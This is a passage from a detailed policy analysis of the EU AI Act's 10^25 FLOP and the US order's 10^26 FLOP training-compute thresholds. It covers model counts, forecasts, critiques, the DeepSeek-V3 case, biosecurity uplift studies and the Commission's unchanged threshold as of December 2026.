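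He was right about AI systems. When he wrote, about ten of the models now on Epoch AI's list were public, and by mid-2025 there were more than three times as many. If Epoch AI's estimate is accurate, he also guessed correctly that Mistral Large was above the threshold.

Clark's prediction about companies has been less accurate. Seven of the 12 developers on the list had reached 10^25 FLOP by the end of March 2024, and Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, ByteDance and Huawei followed in the next 15 months. The European Commission still wrote in spring 2025 that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. Twelve is only somewhat more than a handful, and some of the 12 may not offer their models in the EU. Clark may have overestimated the number because $10 million buys 10^25 FLOP only under his favourable assumptions, and a company could spend that much and get half the compute.

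Clark, whose own company trains models above the threshold, also argued that governments would have to hire people who can interpret the test results for every model above it. That part of his argument depends more on the number of models than on the number of companies.

### Forecasts for the coming years

In April 2025, Kumar, of the University of Edinburgh, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected the total computation the industry would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148.

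To get from about 30 models to the median forecast of 165 in less than four years, developers would have to add an average of about 37 a year. They added 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025, so the pace would have to increase, but not by very much. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above the threshold to rise each year. Even the bottom of their interval is more than three times the number above the threshold when they wrote.

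The forecast depends on continued growth in spending on training. The shift towards smaller flagship models affects it less than it would affect a forecast for 10^26 FLOP. If a developer cuts a planned run from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25, the model falls below the American threshold but is still at five times the European one.

Epoch AI's projections suggest the same, although they concern 10^26 FLOP. It projects 235 notable models above that level by 2030 in its median scenario, 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. These models would also exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so that threshold would capture at least as many. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a fixed threshold will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

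Its projections may miss many models, because they cover only "notable" ones, such as those that set records, attract many citations or cost a lot to train. This hardly affects counts of the largest models, most of which are notable, but it greatly affects counts that include smaller ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. As the largest training runs grow further beyond 10^25, outsiders will find it harder to count the models above that threshold.

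Erben and colleagues forecast a much wider range in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They extrapolated from Epoch AI's data to three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals together span 25 to 2,007 models.

A range that spans a factor of 80 is little help in planning a regulator's workload, and neither end is plausible. The low end is too low because Epoch AI had already found 33 models by mid-2025, before the first of the three dates. To reach the high end of 2,007 models, each of the 12 known developers would have had to train 167, or hundreds of new companies would have had to enter the field within a year. Nothing in the record of 2023 to 2025 suggests that companies wanted to train so many separate large models, although the largest technology companies could together have afforded the cost, which would be about $21 billion at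 Clark's price for a training run at the threshold. The narrower forecast by Kumar and Manning is the better guide, even though it extends further into the future.

### Who complained, and why

One industry complaint, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is in the German parliament's lobby register. It was a response to the Commission's consultation on its guidelines, before the duties began to apply in August 2025, and does not name the company or association behind it. Its requests for favourable treatment of "proprietary platform services" and of changes that companies make to their own models suggest a large company that both builds models and hosts those of others. Meta is an unlikely author, because the text describes the licence of Meta's Llama 4 models as too restrictive to count as open source.

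The author calls the 10^25 threshold "too blunt" and says it covers a broader range of less capable models than the EU originally intended. The author asks the Commission to raise it to 10^26, but gives no examples or count of wrongly captured models. The author describes compute as the most practical measure for now, ahead of the amount of training data or the size of the investment, but would ideally like regulators to test capabilities directly, and asks for such tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold.

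A more specific objection concerns companies that adapt existing models. The Commission had considered adding the original model's compute to that of the modification. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and a small firm fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^23. The total would be 1.01 × 10^25, and the small firm would become the provider of a model with systemic risk after contributing 2 per cent of the compute. The author warned that companies might avoid even minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

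The final guidelines largely address this objection. Under their one-third rule, the small firm in this example would become a provider only if it used more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The objection still partly applies to the original developer, because its own later training counts towards the total.

Erben and colleagues, whose self-interest is less obvious, reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that 10^25 "would capture too many models", including previous-generation models that probably do not pose systemic risks. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study gives their opinion, not the Commission's.

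By that standard, the European threshold was about right at the end of 2024, when it captured 21 models, but too low by mid-2025, when it captured 33. Several of the 33 were no longer near the frontier. GPT-4 was more than two years old, and Inflection-2's successor was more than a year old.

The presumption looks worse when models are judged by compute. Epoch AI treats a model as near the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates, only six, including Grok-3 itself, used a tenth or more of Grok-3's total. However, some of the best models of the period would also fail this test, because companies were getting better results from smaller training runs. A threshold high enough to exclude the outdated models would therefore have excluded some of the leading ones too.

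Erben and colleagues worried most about the regulator's capacity, because the authorities have limited staff and thoroughly assessing a single model may take substantial expertise. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the Commission gained its powers, or about one for each model on Epoch AI's list. If there are 165 models by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning expect, the same team would have four or five models per person.

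This comparison overstates the problem, because providers evaluate their own models and the AI Office can concentrate on the newest and most capable ones instead of examining every model. The office would still have to receive the notifications, read the documentation and decide on any requests for exemption.

### Why fewer models are subject to the duties

The counts describe models that exceed a number, and several parts of the law make the set of models with active duties smaller.

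Providers do not have to treat every version of a model as a new one. The European Commission has said that different stages of a model's development "do not constitute different models". Epoch AI's list also leaves out variants, but it may still contain more models than there are under the Act's definition. It has separate entries for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If o1 is GPT-4o with further training, the two could be one model under the Act.

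Some of the models may never reach the EU market. Meta had announced Llama 4 Behemoth but was still training it when Epoch AI compiled the list, and companies such as Saudi Aramco may have little reason to offer their models to Europeans. But a company cannot safely assume that an unreleased model is exempt. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that nobody outside the company can use. According to the Commission's answers, the exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

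The later deadline for older models currently has the largest effect. Every model on Epoch AI's list predates the August 2025 cut-off, so in December 2026 the duties applied mainly to newer models that are not on the list. Kumar and Manning's forecast is also a running total, so it includes models that nobody will be using by 2028.

This only partly answers the complaint about previous generations. It spares companies from having to make GPT-4 comply with rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. But the postponement happens only once, and models released since August 2025 will also become outdated. They will stay in the category for as long as their providers offer them, unless the Commission agrees to remove them.

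Providers can also contest a model's classification, and they have better arguments when the threshold captures outdated models. A company that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can point to much stronger models and argue that its own does not match them. The makers of video generators such as Sora and Veo might argue that their models cannot help with weapons in the ways that worry regulators.

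The legal analysis *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) would give providers a further argument. It reads Article 51 as requiring a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it elsewhere. On this reading, proof that a model is among the most capable in the world would not be enough to classify it as a model with systemic risk.

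Rebuttal has practical limits as a remedy for a threshold that is too low. Erben and colleagues point out that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, when there is no model to test. The provider could then argue its case only by comparing the planned model with existing models of a similar design. Each request also adds to the officials' workload, which is already part of the complaint about the threshold. If dozens of providers asked for exemptions each year, the Commission would have to decide case by case which models to exempt, although the threshold was supposed to sort models automatically.

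The remaining defence is that the presumption affects few companies. All 12 developers on the list are large companies or well-funded AI firms, which is a good answer to the fear that the Act would burden start-ups and universities. Compliance may also cost less than the number of models suggests, because a company can reuse most of its procedures from one model to the next, as OpenAI could for its eight models on the list.

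### What capture costs a provider

When a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its provider takes on the duties in Article 55 in addition to those that apply to every general-purpose model. Meeting these extra duties mostly requires more staff, computing power and time.

The code of practice that providers can use to show compliance gives an idea of the organisation required. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the European Commission, explains one of the code's commitments. A provider must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing how it handles systemic risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. It must describe this arrangement in its safety and security framework, the document that sets out its approach to systemic risk. It must also give the people in these roles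 enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote what the code calls a healthy risk culture.

A company the size of Google can assign these roles to existing departments, but they are a heavier burden for a firm with a small staff that has spent 20 million euros on a training run. The Act eases this burden somewhat by requiring the code's reporting commitments for models with systemic risk to reflect differences in providers' size and capacity. The study also considers proportionality, a general principle of EU law, when interpreting the commitment.

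Each model adds evaluation costs, though each variant does not necessarily do so. According to the submission in the German lobby register, the third draft of the code let a provider skip the safety process for a model derived from one that had already completed it, if the new model scored no higher than the original on any leading test of general capability, within a small margin of error. The submission recommended that the Commission require this only for a majority of the relevant test categories. Under the draft's stricter condition, a company that improved its model slightly in one area could have to repeat the whole process.

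Developers that publish their weights cannot correct every copy of a model after release or stop people from removing its safeguards. The Commission therefore says that providers of open-source models with systemic risk may have to assess and reduce the risks before release. For companies such as Meta, this moves much of the work to before release, when delays cost the most.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the earlier approach as very cooperative, and says the requests show that the AI Office now expects companies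 to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk and to have their documents ready.

The potential penalty is largest, relative to size, for the smallest companies above the threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below 500 million euros, the maximum is therefore 15 million euros, which is more than Clark's estimate of the cost of training a model to 10^25 FLOP.

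## Did either figure mark where danger begins?

Neither figure marked a point at which AI models become dangerous. American and European officials both used the leading models of 2023 as a reference point, and critics object that the thresholds therefore follow the state of the art instead of a measured level of harm. The critics describe the two numbers correctly, but whether this is a fault depends on what a threshold is for, because a poor indicator of danger can still be a sensible way to choose which models to examine.

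### Two numbers read off the same models

GPT-4's estimated compute falls between the two thresholds. If OpenAI had stopped at a tenth of that amount and no other company had gone further, officials who wanted to cover the best models, or to exclude every existing one, would have chosen thresholds about a tenth as high. The amount of compute needed to build a dangerous model would have been the same.

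The best-known version of this criticism comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) wrote that no policy had justified 10^26 or 10^25 "rather than a number smaller or larger". She thinks a government should be able to name the risks it expects to reduce by scrutinising models at its threshold, and should have evidence of how those risks grow with compute.

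Hooker compares the thresholds with the birth weight below which hospitals give infants extra care. That limit has lasted because doctors know how birth weights vary, and the pattern hardly changes from year to year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds aviation authorities' limits for obstacles near airports. In both cases, good evidence connects the measured quantity to the harm.

*Data-Centric AI Governance*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, more bluntly describes the compute thresholds as having "no basis in outcomes or technical reality". It also lists the 10^26 figure as appearing in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published a few months before the executive order, so the White House may have adopted a number that was already in circulation.

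These critics are not entirely independent, since Cohere's primer draws heavily on Hooker's essay. The primer also describes both thresholds as approximations of the compute used for the most advanced models, which fits 10^25 much better than 10^26. Its summary says that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds, but by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 and several other public models had already passed the European threshold of 10^25.

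### How closely compute tracks danger

Hooker also makes the stronger claim that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for any fixed number of operations to separate risky models from safe ones.

Part of her evidence is that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data, which can expose private information. These tendencies appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so both thresholds are much too high for these familiar harms.

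The American order addressed other dangers, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, so this objection largely doesn't apply to it. The objection is stronger against the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and society. Heim and Koessler reply that compute thresholds should not be used for every problem. They point out that the Act deals with copyright through duties that apply to all general-purpose models, and with discrimination largely through rules on how people use AI.

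Hooker's other evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms it with only 8 billion parameters. Training the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much. Hooker also followed a public leaderboard of downloadable models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent.

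These examples show that compute is a poor way to rank models from different developers and years. They are weaker evidence about the two thresholds, because all the models in them are below 10^25 FLOP. Developers had also improved their data and methods between Falcon and Llama 3. Heim and Koessler note that a model generally gets worse if its developer cuts the compute and keeps the same methods.

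The Berkeley paper's examples are less relevant. In one, an image model with 170 million parameters beats another with 3 billion at marking objects in pictures, by 81.7 to 73.4 on a standard accuracy score. Both are specialised tools, while regulators were worried about general-purpose models that take thousands of times more computation to train. In another, image classifiers improved in less than a year while the computation needed to process one image fell by 42 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure the computation used in training.

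Hooker's more damaging argument is that scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, while what the model will be able to do is much harder to forecast. The ability to write code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than a hundred models. An official choosing 10^26 in 2023 would have had to forecast dangerous abilities at five times the compute of GPT-4, with no model of that size to check the forecast against.

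By 2024, xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences, had exceeded the lower American threshold, for biological models, by a factor of six. Hooker writes that such models do not seem to pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones, so the threshold may have been too low. This is a judgement, since she does not report a test of their dangers.

A final difficulty is that developers can improve a model after its main training. They can let it reason step by step, give it tools, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. Hooker cites an estimate, as do Heim and Koessler, that such techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the low end of that range, GPT-4 with these techniques would perform like a model trained with about 10^26 FLOP without them.

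Heim and Koessler answer that regulators should judge finished systems such as ChatGPT, not the bare models they are built on. They suggest that a regulator could also leave a margin of about a factor of ten for later improvements. A regulator who thought danger began near 10^26 FLOP could then reasonably set the threshold at 10^25. That would give the European figure a basis in safety, but no official quoted in the public record gave this reason.

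### What early tests found

The most direct evidence about danger comes from experiments in which people tried to use chatbots for harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4.

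Participants answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the questions. Expert graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| Group | Increase in accuracy with GPT-4 (points) | Increase in completeness with GPT-4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.88 | 0.82 |
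| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, which meant that each difference needed stronger evidence to count as significant. OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. With 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects, so it could not rule out a moderate one.

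The study also had practical limits. Participants worked alone for no more than five hours, and GPT-4 could not browse the web or use other tools. The participants answered questions but did no laboratory work, and OpenAI thought laboratory work was more likely than access to information to hold back an attacker.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a different experiment at RAND, an American research institute, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Walsh (2024) describes the experiment's design in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Fifteen three-person teams each planned a biological attack based on one of four scenarios. All had internet access, and for each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot.

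Experts then judged whether the plans were feasible. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a forum post that quotes the results, the plans made with chatbots were "statistically indistinguishable" from the others, and none was viable. Walsh warned that RAND may have overstated the result by announcing that such models do not increase the risk of an attack, because RAND had tested only planning. RAND did not name the chatbots, so nobody can match the result to an amount of compute.

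Both studies describe the models of 2023, which much more capable models have since overtaken, but they show what researchers knew when the thresholds were new. A model with about twice the European threshold's compute gave little measurable help with biological threats, so there was no sign that this danger began at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers had no known model to test at 10^26 FLOP. Both studies came out in January 2024, after Biden had signed the order and negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, so neither government could have based its figure on them.

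OpenAI wrote that it was not clear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so better experiments alone would not have produced a threshold.

OpenAI's experiment also illustrates Hooker's objection that two models with the same training compute can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. OpenAI gave the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. By one count, refusals or errors occurred in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the biologists'. The two versions would be almost indistinguishable under a threshold based on compute.

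The American order deliberately disregarded safeguards. A government worried about misuse has good reason to do so, because a thief or a determined user may be able to remove them.

### DeepSeek-V3, a miss below both thresholds

The clearest case of a highly capable model below both thresholds came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

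6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24, by a separate calculation, and concludes that the model follows the known scaling laws.

The hardware figures are consistent with this. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time would require each chip to average about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Reaching 10^25 would require an average of about 10^15, slightly more than that peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic, but reaching 10^25 would still require the chips to run at half their 8-bit peak, the top of the usual range.

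DeepSeek also trained the model on material generated by its R1 series of reasoning models. The AI Act's explanation of cumulative compute mentions "synthetic data generation", so the compute used to generate this material might count towards the total. It is very unlikely to have raised the total to 10^25 FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if the R1 model was the same size, DeepSeek would have needed to generate about 90 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, six times as many as in the main training set.

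The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with other 2024 models, using scores from tests that DeepSeek ran itself. The tests cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), mathematics (MATH-500) and repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified). All scores are percentages.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
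| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 75.9 | 59.1 | 90.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 80.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 73.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 3.8 × 10^25 | 72.6 | 49.9 | 74.6 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3.6 × 10^25 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 50.8 |

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is the most reliable, because Meta published that model's compute, while the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are estimates based on test scores. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on all four tests with less than a tenth of the compute. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, compared the two models' chip-hours and found that Meta had used 11 times as many as DeepSeek.

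Tests by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, also found DeepSeek-V3 strong. The model scored 56 per cent on GPQA and 85 per cent on MATH-500, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's $5.6M Chinese LLM wonder shakes up the AI elite*. These scores are a few points below the ones DeepSeek reported for its model, but above the ones it reported for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

The European threshold narrowly missed Qwen-2.5 72B, though this case is less famous. The model used about a fifth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but came close to it on three of the four tests and beat it on mathematics.

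European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged in spring 2025 that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* also reports his view that many models were probably above the threshold. His remarks therefore imply that the threshold missed some models it should cover and covered others it should not. He added that the AI Office could designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, and Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider this for DeepSeek.

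DeepSeek-V3 is a strong counterexample to 10^25 FLOP as a test of capability. It is only weak evidence against the threshold as a test of danger, because the tests in the table do not measure help with weapons or cyberattacks and so do not show that a dangerous model escaped regulation. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were harmless, a model that only matched them probably was too. But anyone who thinks those models needed special scrutiny would have to say the same of DeepSeek-V3.

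### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error in predicting text, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability more risk, but none of these connections is perfect. For example, if each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

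They conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for regulators and developers to study, and that the results of that study should determine which safeguards a model needs. They give similar examples from other fields, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. That number isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

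It makes sense to set a threshold for where danger begins by reference to the best existing models. On that basis, according to Heim and Koessler, a regulator should choose 10^25 FLOP only if it has concluded that models like GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra should be regulated, and 10^26 FLOP only if it believes that no existing model has worrying capabilities.

Both positions were defensible in 2023. Early tests of GPT-4 gave some support to the belief behind the 10^26 threshold, but they were too small to make the more cautious European position unreasonable.

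Heim and Koessler's framework still includes the idea of a danger line. They want policymakers to ask which values of a metric are those "at which models start to pose these risks", and they give 10^26 operations as an example. Neither they nor the US government had evidence that risks started there. The filter argument works only if the figure marks where to start looking for risks.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, also says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter". It warns that they may exclude small models with harmful capabilities and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless ones to assess. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in late 2024. The experts generally agreed that different kinds of threshold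 should serve different purposes, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

Hooker's own proposal is closer to this position than her criticism suggests. She would rank models on an index of several measures and examine those in the top 5 to 10 per cent. That threshold would also be relative to other models, and she defends it by pointing to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and so rises with incomes. So she objects to relying on compute alone and to writing a fixed number into the rules, not to comparing models with each other.

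Her objection to a fixed number is hard to answer because the largest models use more compute each year, while reaching a given ability takes less. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, was at least as capable with less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, a reduction of nearly threefold a year. Even if 10^25 FLOP had marked the start of some danger in 2023, it would not have done so for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this kind of efficiency gain the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance.

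### What the two laws were looking for

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and mentions no level of harm. Heim and Koessler read the definition as referring to a group of models that changes over time, because lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant the best models at that date.

This definition doesn't reliably identify dangerous models. If every model were harmless, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the definition once other models had moved far enough ahead, even though it would give just as much help as before. The Commission can also designate models with equivalent capabilities or impact, but it starts from the same comparison.

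The critics are therefore right that 10^25 FLOP does not mark where danger begins, but the Act does not require it to. The better test is whether the threshold picks out models that match the most advanced ones. It did this fairly well at the end of 2023. A year later, it missed DeepSeek-V3, which had outperformed one of the leading open models, but still covered several models that had fallen behind.

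The filter argument supports only some of the duties that follow from crossing the European threshold, namely notifying the Commission and evaluating the model. Providers must also reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that these duties may seem to be more than a compute threshold should trigger. They would have the code of practice adjust the required measures to evaluation results, and they welcome the provider's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

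The American order's threshold fit its definition less well. The order defined dual-use foundation models by the dangers they posed, but its default threshold came from a comparison with the models of 2023. The threshold could therefore have missed some models that met the definition and included others that did not. This did little harm because the main consequence of crossing the threshold was a duty to report, and a crude filter works well for that.

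The American figure, however, depended more on a forecast. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, defends such thresholds. It proposes setting one above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5, so that governments could have the next generation of models tested for new dangers. If the tests found none, governments could raise the threshold again. The plan assumes that new dangers will probably appear first in models trained with record amounts of compute. But GPT-5 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold would probably have missed it.

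## Could the figures be changed, and what did regulators do?

The US and the EU both let officials change their thresholds without a new law, but by December 2026 neither figure had changed. The Commerce Department lost its power to revise the 10^26 threshold when Trump revoked the executive order. The European Commission still has its power but has not used it, despite almost two years of requests to update the 10^25 threshold. California and New York have put 10^26 into state law, and the US federal government has turned to classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

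### The Commission's power to change 10^25

An EU law normally changes only if the Commission proposes an amendment and the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the compute threshold among the parts of the AI Act that the Commission can amend by itself. It does this by adopting a delegated act under Article 97, after consulting experts from the member states. The Parliament or the Council, where the governments sit, can block the act within three months, or six if either extends the period. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law.

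Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to use this power: it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission accepts in its general FAQ that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the Act sets no date for a first review and lets the Commission judge when a change is necessary. Lawmakers were stricter about the list of high-risk uses of AI, which the Commission must review every year.

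Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold, and they support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, as DeepSeek did, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more companies exceed it, which is a reason to raise the threshold, at least if its purpose is to identify the leading models. The Act does not explain how to weigh one against the other.

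### Two years of requests

The French government called for an urgent review of the threshold in a document dated 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the American order. It wanted the threshold updated by 2 August, when the duties would start to apply. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported the request for MLex, a regulatory news service. In the same document, France asked for a pause in new legislation. This is compatible with updating the threshold, because a delegated act changes the figure without reopening the law.

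By July, Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), both countries wanted to ease the burden on local firms. Few local firms were affected at the time. Mistral AI was the only EU-based developer on Epoch AI's list, and its Mistral Large model was only just above the threshold. A higher threshold would also have helped any European company planning a larger model.

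Pressure to revise the threshold came from experts as well as from governments with companies to protect. Among the experts was Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The experts also wanted a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already lets providers contest a classification.

The Commission planned to tell the member states its intentions on 18 September 2025, at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives discuss the Act. That meeting was postponed to 24 October for reasons unrelated to compute. *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributes the postponement to delays to an industrial AI strategy and to the national authorities that would supervise the Act.

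The Commission also preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider package to simplify the EU's digital rules. It published the package on 19 November 2025, and the resulting amendments to the AI Act passed the following summer. Changing 10^25 therefore required a separate delegated act, which had to compete with the Commission's other work on the Act.

In February 2026 the Commission seemed to be planning a review of the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission ranked the measures it still had to adopt. The review was among the priorities, but procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines, came first. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, presumably those it uses to designate models below the threshold.

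Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. He described the issue as a test of how the Commission would reconcile keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. In April 2026, a company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP had to prepare for all the duties, even though they might soon stop applying.

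### The position in December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's online text of the Act marks every passage that this law changed, and Article 51 has no such mark. None of the amending law's 47 recitals, the opening paragraphs in which lawmakers explain their reasons, begins with a reference to Article 51 or to training compute in the online copy *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the amendments to practical problems such as missing technical standards.

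The threshold also seems to have become a lower priority. At its meeting on 18 November 2026, the AI Board discussed AI incidents, the automation of AI research, industrial uses and national enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions no plan to revise the threshold. The next meeting is due in early March.

The Commission can apply the rules for models above 10^25 FLOP to a powerful model below it by designating that model, and lawyers thought in 2025 that it would probably consider this for DeepSeek. The Commission's FAQ describes the power without giving an example, and its account of the November meeting mentions no designation. This is only weak evidence that it has designated no models, because it could have announced a decision elsewhere.

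By late 2026 some campaigners were more concerned about whether providers report their compute truthfully than about where the threshold is set. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the compute figures. A revised threshold would depend on the same declarations.

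If the Commission raises the figure, the timing will matter for the models of 2023 and 2024, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A delegated act adopted by the beginning of May 2027 could take effect before then. If the Parliament or the Council extended its scrutiny, the act would have to be adopted by the beginning of February. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover GPT-4 or any other model from those two years with a numerical estimate from Epoch AI, since the highest estimate is 5.0 × 10^25. If the change took effect before the deadline, providers would never have to meet the systemic-risk duties for these models unless the Commission designated them individually.

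### The proposal to move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues make the most detailed case for a new figure in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recommend 10^26 FLOP, the same number as in the American order, but they base it on how many models a regulator can examine properly, whereas the Biden administration set its threshold to be above every existing model.

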